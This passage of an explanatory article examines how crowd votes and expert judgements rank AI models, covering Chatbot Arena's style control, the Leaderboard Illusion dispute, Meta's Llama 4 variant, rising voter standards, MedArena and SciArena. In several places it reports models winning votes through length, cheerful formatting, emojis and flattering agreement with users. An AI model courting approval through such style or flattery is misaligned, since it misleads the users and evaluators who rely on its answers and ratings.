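| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% |

On endorsement, the lay average seems to match the experts as well as the experts match each other. That comparison gives the lay raters an advantage, because averaging ratings removes some of the individual variation. Single lay raters barely agreed with each other about endorsement (0.08 on a similar scale). The experts' figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The detection rate is more informative because it uses only cases on which both experts agreed. The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 cases that both experts identified as endorsement.

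The lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. In a much larger set of replies, scored by model judges, the friend endorsed the writer's view more than the default did, and the therapist endorsed it less. A public vote on helpfulness would therefore have shown little difference between replies that a counsellor might want to treat very differently. Chi and colleagues didn't ask the experts which reply they preferred, so the study can't show that the two groups would have ranked the versions differently.

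*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in 200 text conversations in which a human offered support. Three experts trained in theories of empathic communication rated the conversations on 21 measures, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's feelings. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between models and experts, and 0.33 between crowd workers and experts. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for crowd workers, but its detailed results have a median of 0.33.

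Although some crowd workers had an hour of training, the average of several workers' ratings was still further from the experts' ratings than those were from each other. In 48% of the conversations where the experts thought the supporter had dismissed the other person's feelings, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in this way.

For six measures, however, Kumar and colleagues could also compare the ratings with those of the people who had received the support. The crowd workers agreed with the recipients more closely (median kappa of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that crowd workers and recipients may both have been too generous, which would make their ratings similar even if they shared no insight. But if the aim is to learn whether a message made someone feel understood, that person's own account is a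 strong candidate for the standard to judge by, and the experts' ratings matched it poorly.

Fiction provides the clearest case of opposite preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked professionally trained writers and three AI models to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The expert readers were 28 people with a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. Neither group knew who wrote each passage. When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the experts judged the AI passage better written in about 27% of comparisons, and the general readers in about 57% (both converted from the published odds ratios).

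The experts agreed moderately with each other on writing quality (a kappa of 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). The experts may have had a professional bias because they had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. The disagreement between the two groups also depended on the kind of AI text. When the researchers trained a model further on one author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages, the experts in 58% of comparisons and the general readers in 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which uses the majority verdict on each passage instead of individual votes, reports that this extra training cut the gap between the groups from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points.

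Experts and the public sometimes both prefer AI answers to human ones. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports that licensed therapists generally rated chatbots' answers above those of human therapists, and that general participants showed a similar pattern. The licensed therapists scored ChatGPT's answers significantly higher on all six measures.

Some studies ask the two groups such different questions that they can't produce an agreement rate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. This design can show whether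 laypeople trust the answers that physicians consider accurate, but measuring how often the two groups prefer the same model would require asking both for a preference.

### Why an agreement rate doesn't settle the ranking

Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 55 of 100 battles, and the crowd makes the same choice as the experts in 80. The crowd's ranking then depends on the other 20 battles:

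| How the 20 mismatches fall | Battles A wins with the crowd |
|---|---|
| At random: 11 favour B and 9 favour A | 53 |
| 13 favour B and 7 favour A | 49 |
| All 20 favour B | 35 |
| All 20 favour A | 75 |

In the first row, the crowd gets each battle wrong with the same 20% probability, whichever model the experts chose. A loses 11 of its 55 wins and gains 9 of B's 45, which leaves it with 53. In general, if $p$ is A's share of wins with the experts and $e$ is the probability of a random error, its share with the crowd is

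$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as the error rate $e$ is below one half, random errors shrink A's lead but can't reverse it. An error rate of 20%, for example, reduces A's share of the votes from 55% to 53%. More votes can make up for this. It would take about 380 battles to detect a 55% share at the usual 95% confidence level and about 1,070 to detect a 53% share, so the crowd needs nearly three times as many votes as the experts to establish the same order.

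Systematic errors favour one model more often than the other, perhaps because its answers are longer or friendlier. They don't all have to favour the same model. If crowd and experts disagree on 20 of 100 comparisons, a 13 to 7 split of those disagreements in B's favour is enough to put B ahead, even though the agreement rate is still 80%. More votes don't correct this, since they only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong result.

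The general readers of fiction agreed with each other about a passage barely more often than chance would predict, but as a group they favoured AI writing by a margin far too large to be an accident. Low agreement within a crowd therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will cancel out.

A systematic error can change a ranking only if it affects some models more than others. Kumar and colleagues found that crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 measures. If they had raised every conversation's rating by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same. The order could change if some supporters benefited more than others, as those who dismissed people's feelings may have done. Similarly, a preference for long answers won't affect a ranking of models that all write at the same length.

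Researchers can find such errors only if they report which model gained from the mismatches. The published win rates from the Chatbot Arena check allow a rough estimate. The crowd and the first expert disagreed on about 27 of every 100 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, and GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was about 8 points lower with the crowd than with the expert. If there were no ties, the crowd chose Llama in around 18 of those 27 mismatches and GPT-4 Turbo in the other 9. This doesn't prove that the crowd was biased towards Llama, because random errors also take more wins from a model that wins most of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's lead was large enough that neither kind of error reversed it.

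The leading models of late 2026 are rated so closely that a few disagreements between crowd voters and experts could reverse their order. Ratings on Arena's November list predict that the first model would win 54 of 100 battles against the tenth. If experts preferred the tenth model's answer in 5 of those 54 battles and agreed with the crowd on the rest, they would favour the tenth by 51 to 49.

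## What pulls crowd votes away from expert judgement?

A crowd's mistakes change a ranking only if they help some models more than others. On Arena, the best-documented source of such mistakes is how answers look, and the site adjusts its ratings to correct for this. Developers can also benefit by choosing which versions of a model to test and release. Voters' standards have also changed over time.

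### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many users thought Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, attributes part of such results to presentation. The group counted four features of every answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature $f$ it calculated the relative difference between the two answers in a battle:

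$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

An extra 20 tokens counts for a lot if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens (0.33), but for almost nothing if they have 520 and 500 (0.02). LMSYS put the four differences on a common scale, $z_1$ to $z_4$, and added them to the Bradley–Terry regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

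Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly voters respond to one feature. This method, called style control, works because the difference in length varies from battle to battle. The regression attributes A's wins to length if A wins mainly when its answer is longer, and to A's strength if A wins just as often with the shorter answer.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 rating points, which would turn an even match into a 56% chance of winning. If model A wins 60% of its battles with model B and its answers are always that much longer, correcting for length would cut its lead from 70 points to 27.

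These are some of the changes in rank that LMSYS reported:

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the correction for formatting than from the correction for length, even though length generally influences voters more. The effect of correcting for a feature depends on how much that feature influences voters and how much the model's answers differ from its rivals' in that respect.

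In 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to sort answers into five grades from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to make fun of them. When the correction included tone and emojis, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

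The right correction varies with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so in August 2025 the site went back to uncorrected ratings for its search leaderboard. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two biases in battles that it had inserted into ordinary chats. Voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

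Style control can remove part of a real difference in quality. A model that sets out its reasoning on a hard problem may write a longer and better answer, and the regression may then attribute some of the improvement to length. LMSYS gave this example and said it would need randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

The correction also misses any trait it doesn't measure. If an answer of ordinary length and tone confidently makes a false claim, the model keeps any votes the claim wins. The correction misses much flattery too. A measure of tone may catch gushing praise, but a reply that calmly agrees with a visitor's mistaken account of a quarrel would probably count as neutral.

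Some of the same influences affect experts. When Wu and Aji had helpfulness rated separately, their experts favoured long answers more strongly than the crowd workers did, so an expert ranking may also need a correction for length. Both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes, but the experts were better at finding factual errors. Replacing people with model judges wouldn't remove the problem, since Feuer (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that such judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

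### Surge AI's attack on the voters

Surge AI argues that no correction can fix Arena's ranking because the votes are poor. The company says it examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says voters skim for two seconds and choose whichever answer has the most bold text, bullet points and emojis.

In one of its examples, voters preferred an answer claiming that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one over an answer that correctly explained the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who followed the winning answer could have nearly twice as much batter as the pan should hold. In the other example, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

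Surge sells expert annotation, so it stands to gain if AI developers stop trusting free votes from the public. Its post doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it treated ties, and two examples can't show how common such mistakes are. The post also gives no measurements to support its two-second figure.

Surge's 52% disagreement rate is also weaker evidence against crowd votes than it seems, because many of the disagreements could be between reasonable people looking at two similar answers. If Surge counted ties, it agreed with the crowd 48% of the time. In the VisionArena study, PhD students agreed with the crowd on 56% of battles with ties included, and with each other on only 59%.

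Surge's claim about what corrections can do is better supported. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. That should catch someone who clicks at random, but a sincere voter who believes the wrong answer about cake pans looks normal. Such mistakes distort the ranking if some models' errors are more convincing than others', and the 500 votes don't show whether they are.

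### Testing many versions and publishing one

Presentation affects votes on whatever models the site offers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about how developers choose those models. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and others were at universities and a non-profit institute. They started the study after noticing that a Cohere model was appearing in fewer battles than proprietary rivals.

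Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected battles from the site and asked its anonymous models who made them. The answers suggested that Meta was testing 27 private variants and Google 10. Another 16 Meta variants were on the separate image leaderboard. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so a few of these attributions may be wrong.

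How much luck inflates the best rating depends on the number of variants. If the variants are equally good and their errors are normally distributed with standard error $s$, the highest of $N$ ratings is expected to be too high by

$$\text{inflation} = c_N \times s$$

where $c_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is 1.54. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten equally good variants will therefore score about 15 points too high:

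| Variants tested | $c_N$ | Expected inflation if $s$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Roughly 1,200 evenly matched battles without ties would give a standard error of 10 points, which means a 95% margin of error of about 20 points.

The researchers tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

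LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could release only the second copy would still have gained 17 points over the first by luck.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although the paper's summary of findings gives 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

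The formula explains most of the difference. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should score about 14 points too high, or slightly less with ties. That is close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27, so most of the variation would have to come from how much voters liked the variants rather than from luck.

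Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10. The best-scoring variant will be about 34 points above the average. About 7 of those points come from luck, and the other 27 reflect a real difference in voters' preferences. LMArena says this kind of selection is good because it helps developers find their best models. It does help people who share the voters' tastes, but if the winning variant is more popular because it writes longer and more cheerful answers, choosing it could widen the gap between the crowd's ranking and an expert's.

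LMArena also says that luck soon disappears from a rating because new votes keep coming in. If luck puts a model 15 points too high after 1,200 battles, another 1,200 should cut the error to about 8 points, and cutting it to 1.5 would take 10,800 new battles in all. The inflation is therefore largest just after release.

If developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score, an expert ranking would be more vulnerable than a crowd ranking because it usually rests on fewer judgements. With 120 battles per model, the standard error would be about 32 points, and the best of ten equally good versions would score almost 50 points too high. The cost of experts makes repeated trials less likely, but an organiser would still need to report how many versions each developer had tried.

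### The Llama 4 case

Meta's 27 variants appeared on the site shortly before the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta promoted a high Chatbot Arena score for one of the new models, Maverick, but the score came from Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different version from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's organisers called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the public version to the site. The Decoder reports that the public version did significantly worse.

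Surge AI says that when someone asked the tuned experimental model for the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. The model was among those that fell when Arena later adjusted its ratings for tone and emojis. The case is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes and gain a rating that its public model doesn't deserve. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from trying many variants.

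LMArena first defended private testing by saying that it published scores only for models that developers had released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that a developer could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. He asked for a footnote beside every leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. Readers could then see whether all the variants did well or only one did, through luck or careful tuning.

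### Unequal battles and missing models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that some models appeared in far more battles than others. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day in the sample, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. LMArena says it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience.

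Extra battles make a Bradley–Terry rating more precise but don't in themselves raise it. In July 2025 LMArena improved its weighting of battles by giving less weight to those that appear often. This widens the confidence intervals, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The bigger advantage is data, because each battle gives a developer another real prompt and often a vote. The researchers estimated that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, open-weight models 29.7%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected to an earlier claim of 8.8% for "open source" models, saying it left out open-weight models such as Llama and that the true share for open models was 40.9%. The paper's later figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the numbers but still disagree about whether the distribution was fair.

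Old models disappear from battles, too. The researchers counted 205 of the 243 models as "silently deprecated", meaning that the site had almost stopped showing them and hadn't announced it. The site officially listed only 47 models as retired. By the paper's count, the site had dropped 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

Removing a model can distort a crowd ranking if visitors later start asking different kinds of questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D was removed before the second kind became common, the ranking still included its early losses but missed the wins it would have had later. The final ranking put B and C too high and A and D too low.

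Prompts on the real site did change. Russian ones, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. However, the simulation shows only that removing models can change the ranking, and the paper doesn't measure how much removals changed the actual leaderboard. Experts would avoid this problem if they judged every model on the same tasks at the same time, but an expert leaderboard that ran for years, with models coming and going, could still have it.

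### Training on Arena's data

To find out how much Arena's data might help a developer, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. All three had the same amount of training, but the share of examples from Arena was 0%, 30% or 70%. The researchers tested them on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model judge compared the Arena-Hard answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

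| Share of Arena data | Wins on Arena-Hard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that training on Arena data leads to overfitting, in which a model improves on one test without improving more generally.

LMArena replies that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the real site. This objection is fair, especially as Feuer found that model judges have strong style preferences. MMLU is also a weak test of overfitting, because a model could learn to give clearer and more useful answers to visitors' questions without learning more of the facts in a multiple-choice exam.

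Some prompts on LMArena recur, which makes it easier for developers to prepare their models for the site. One study found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. LMArena has since limited how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. This makes memorising questions less useful, but developers can still learn which subjects and styles of answer are popular.

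Developers could use experts' judgements in the same way. A developer with thousands of verdicts from a panel of lawyers could train a model to write what those lawyers liked. That might improve the model's legal work, or it might only teach it the panel's habits. Having different lawyers judge the model on new tasks would help show which had happened.

### What Arena changed

LMArena denies giving large companies special treatment. It says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for. It adds that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the suggestion that Cohere was shut out, though the paper says some of Cohere's private tests were part of the study. Even if the rules were open to everyone, they could still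 mostly benefit companies that knew about them and had many variants to test.

The researchers asked the site to publish the score of every variant, limit private tests to perhaps three at a time, and remove equal shares of open and proprietary models. Arena has adopted some of their ideas about transparency, but its rules as of late October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants before release. Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a model before its rating has settled. The rules set no fixed limit on variants and do not require the scores of abandoned ones to be published.

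Arena has made three changes that address the criticisms. It now marks a rating as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, and removes the mark once there are enough new votes. In 2025 it proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes for models from large private tests, but the current rules give no number. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. The third change responds directly to the Llama 4 case. When a developer offers a model on Arena before its wider release, the developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

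### Voters who became harder to please

A ranking can also change because voters' standards change from one year to the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only battles between "frozen" models, whose versions were supposed to stay fixed, and measured how often voters chose "both are bad".

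In their account, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the voter's standard:

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities the voter perceives, and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept. Rejections can increase because $r$ rises or because voters look more closely and notice more faults. They can also increase because the answers get worse, perhaps due to a hidden change to the model or harder questions from visitors.

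For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. Chen and colleagues then tested other explanations by restricting the comparison:

| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 points |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
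| Only within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 points |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |
| First recorded votes of newcomers, by date of arrival | 1.25 points |

The first four rows make it unlikely that harder prompts, altered models or a new page design explain the whole rise. The fifth and sixth show that the rise didn't come only from more critical people replacing the original voters. Newcomers also had higher standards than earlier newcomers, presumably because they had already used better AI elsewhere.

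The evidence has some gaps. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so several people in one office could count as one voter. Their data contain no text, so prompts could have become harder in ways their controls missed. The data also can't show whether voters demanded more or noticed more faults, or whether standards kept rising after August 2024, when the data end.

The higher standards had little effect on which model voters preferred. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the battles in which the voter picked a winner, and that share stayed steady. It was less stable in the study's first months, from May 2023 onward, when there were few votes. Arena's ranking is therefore much less vulnerable to rising standards than any measure of visitor satisfaction.

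The gaps between ratings are less reliable, because the site counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose voters pick a winner in 70% of battles and choose the stronger model in two-thirds of those. That model will lead by about 83 points. If voters become harder to satisfy and pick a winner in only 56% of battles, still choosing the stronger model in two-thirds of those, a fit to the new votes would give a lead of about 66 points. The gap would look smaller even though the models and the voters' preferences between them hadn't changed.

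Raw satisfaction can be even more misleading about progress. An average model in the battles of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet the share of votes rejecting both answers rose slightly over the same period, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Keeping some old models in the battles helps separate the two changes. Chen and colleagues took 18 frozen models and, for each one, estimated the change in standards from pairs that didn't include it. Subtracting this change reduced the average monthly rise in rejections from 1.40 points to 0.19. Arena therefore has another reason to be careful about retiring models, because it needs some unchanged ones to compare votes from different years.

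Their study had no expert raters, but experts also use new models and may come to expect more from them. A written scoring guide could slow this change without preventing it, because people can become stricter about what counts as "clear" or "complete". An organiser could check for this by mixing some of the previous year's answers in with the new ones and seeing whether the experts gave them the same marks.

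## What changes when only experts may vote?

Since specialists catch errors that crowd voters miss, an obvious remedy is to let only specialists vote. Organisers can have experts bring their own questions, or invite them to judge answers to a set list. Arena also has a leaderboard called Arena Expert, but anyone can vote on it:

| Design | Who asks the questions | Who votes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
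| Experts' own questions | the experts who vote | the same experts | MedArena |
| Set questions | the organisers | invited experts | MT-Bench |
| Expert-level prompts | the public, with a model as filter | the public | Arena Expert |

Experts who ask their own questions know the subject and what they need the answer for. If the questions come from a set list, several experts can judge the same answers, which lets organisers measure how often they agree, but the experts may have no use for the answers. Arena Expert selects the questions but not the judges.

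### Harder prompts, same voters

Arena Expert uses a language model, DeepSeek V3, to filter prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the model classifies each prompt by whether its wording suggests an expert's knowledge or reasoning. It isn't given the answers or the identity of the person who typed the prompt. About 5.5% of prompts pass, and LMArena applies its usual rating method to the votes on them.

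A prompt's wording is weak evidence of who wrote it. One of LMArena's examples is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might write that, but so might a student who couldn't tell a sound proof from a faulty one. Experts also ask simple questions. A verified clinician on MedArena asked how to treat moderate asthma, a question that could easily have come from a patient.

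LMArena admits that its labels are noisier than human experts' labels would be. But the method doesn't support attributing the prompts to "expert users", as LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* does, or to "expert contributors", as Arena's help page does.

Counting only votes on expert-level prompts changes the ranking. On December 1, 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points on the general leaderboard and Grok 4.1 had 1,465. On expert-level prompts, Opus had 1,545 and Grok had 1,440, which raises Opus's expected share of wins against Grok from 49% to 65%. LMArena says this is because experts have higher standards, but harder questions could have the same effect even if the voters were the same.

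Ratings also spread out more. In samples with equal numbers of votes, LMArena found that the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert-level prompts and 56 on prompts of all kinds. The wider spread makes models easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that their order is right. If voters can't follow difficult proofs and so consistently choose the one that sounds more confident, the gap could widen in favour of the wrong model.

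To check the Arena Expert ranking, LMArena compared it with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, and reported "strong alignment". Five models can be compared directly, but LMArena didn't know which version of Claude Opus 4.1 OpenAI had tested. The rank correlation is 0.9 if it was the version that reasons at length before answering, and 0.6 if it was the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and that other version of Claude scored within 5 points of each other on Arena Expert, too close for the votes to rank them reliably.

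Professionals ask harder questions about their own work, which is a good reason to look at harder prompts separately. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, classified 50.7% of lawyers' prompts about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine as highly difficult. In software, experts and non-experts differed less. An arena that admits only professionals will therefore tend to differ from a public one in its questions as well as its judges.

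### What clinicians asked and preferred

MedArena is the clearest example of an arena for verified professionals. Clinicians sign in through Doximity, a network for medical professionals, or with their National Provider Identifier, an ID number for US healthcare providers (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, *MedArena*, 2025). They then ask their own questions and vote much as visitors do on Arena, and may add a reason for their choice.

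By November 1, 2025, 305 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models. On average, each clinician recorded about five preferences and each model appeared in about 260 comparisons, so the ratings are far less precise than Arena's.

Only about a third of the questions resembled the factual recall that medical exams test. Most of the others concerned treatment, individual cases, paperwork or talking to patients, and a multiple-choice exam would cover little of this. One clinician asked for an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for a heart-failure drug, and another asked for a simple explanation of a patient's prognosis to give the family. About a fifth of the conversations had more than one turn.

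The next table gives MedArena's ratings before and after style control. The last column comes from a copy of Arena's general leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and dates from early April 2025. A dash means there was no clear match:

| Model | MedArena | MedArena with style control | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,139 | 1,093 | 1,380 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1,119 | 1,110 | – |
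| Perplexity's Llama 3.1 Sonar | 1,041 | 1,051 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,031 | 1,023 | 1,354 |
| o3-mini | 1,011 | 1,022 | 1,305 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,004 | 995 | 1,257 |
| o1 | 987 | 994 | 1,351 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 976 | 964 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 882 | 932 | 1,283 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 810 | 823 | 1,271 |

GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had too few battles to be included in the table, although the team's summary puts Gemini 2.5 Pro second. Most ratings have margins of error of 30 to 70 points, so the votes don't show which of the top two models is better or settle the order from third to eighth place.

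Some of the clinicians' comments point out errors that a layperson would be unlikely to spot. One clinician rejected an answer that mistook a sample of brain tissue for liver, and another noticed that a model had cited a nonexistent paper. But the most common reason clinicians gave was depth and detail, at 32% in April 2025. Accuracy comes second in the team's breakdown of the reasons, although the team's summary says clinicians mentioned both detail and clarity more often than accuracy. The reasons also varied by task. Detail accounted for 75% of the reasons given on paperwork and practical questions, and clarity for 60% of those on communicating with patients.

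These reasons can be legitimate. A clinician who needs a letter to a patient is right to care whether the patient will understand it. But one clinician called two answers essentially tied and chose the one with clearer formatting, as a crowd voter might have done.

Overall, clinicians favoured answers with more bold text and were somewhat less likely to choose answers with lists. Length had no statistically significant effect (coefficient 0.118, interval −0.07 to 0.32), but if the scales are comparable, the interval doesn't rule out an effect as strong as the 0.249 that LMSYS found on Chatbot Arena. Correcting for style put GPT-4o ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 50 points, but left the other eight models in the same order. The team concluded that style alone didn't produce the ranking.

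Clinicians spent an average of two and a half minutes on each pair of answers, but the median was 55 seconds. In 55 seconds a clinician can recognise a familiar mistake, but usually can't look up a guideline and check a dose. The students in Chiang and colleagues' check, who had to look up facts, took three to five minutes. A less specialised judge who looks things up could sometimes catch an error that a busy specialist misses.

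### Clinicians against the crowd

Seven models in the table have ratings on both sites. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash come first and second on both lists, and the rank correlation for all seven is 0.71. Fewer than one in twenty random orderings would agree as well. This is reasonable evidence that the two rankings are related, but they differ too much for a hospital to use one in place of the other.

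OpenAI's o1 trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 29 points on Arena and by 152 on MedArena, a difference too large to be just noise in the votes. The style of the answers doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. With style control on both sites, and Arena's published ranks instead of its ratings, the rank correlation between the two sites falls from 0.71 to about 0.4. Style control moved o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up Arena's list, but clinicians on MedArena still ranked them low.

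This analysis compares one early snapshot of Arena with MedArena votes cast until November, and the two sites may not have tested the same version of every model. Arena has since released the full history of its leaderboards, so researchers could match the dates more closely.

Matching the dates still wouldn't show whether the voters or the questions made the difference. Comparing MedArena with crowd votes on medical prompts would help, because the two would differ mainly in who voted. LMArena's results for late 2025 put GPT-4o among the strongest models on prompts about medicine and healthcare, and clinicians liked GPT-4o too, though probably in a different version. This is weak evidence that part of the gap between MedArena and Arena's general list comes from the subject rather than the clinicians' training. A cleaner test would have clinicians and the crowd judge the same answers to medical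 questions.

### Researchers and their citations

SciArena (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects votes from researchers on questions about scientific literature. The team recruited 102 researchers in engineering, healthcare, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. All were PhD or other graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and each had an hour of training before voting. The site is now open to everyone. The team screens newer voters for anomalous behaviour but doesn't describe checking their credentials.

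When a researcher asks a question, SciArena searches a large database of papers and gives the same 30 excerpts to two randomly chosen models. Each model writes an answer with citations. Another model then removes the formatting and standardizes the citations, so neither answer can gain votes with bold text.

By January 11, 2026, SciArena had 20,832 votes. Its expert voters rejected both answers in only 2.8% of them, compared with an average of 17.1% in the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied. So experts aren't always harder to please than the crowd, at least when they judge newer models that have been given relevant papers.

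To measure agreement, Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a closely related field judge 400 of the comparisons. The two made the same choice 82% of the time on average, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When researchers judged the same answers again at least two weeks later, they repeated their choice 94% of the time. Most of the disagreement between two researchers therefore came from stable differences in their views rather than from one person's inconsistency.

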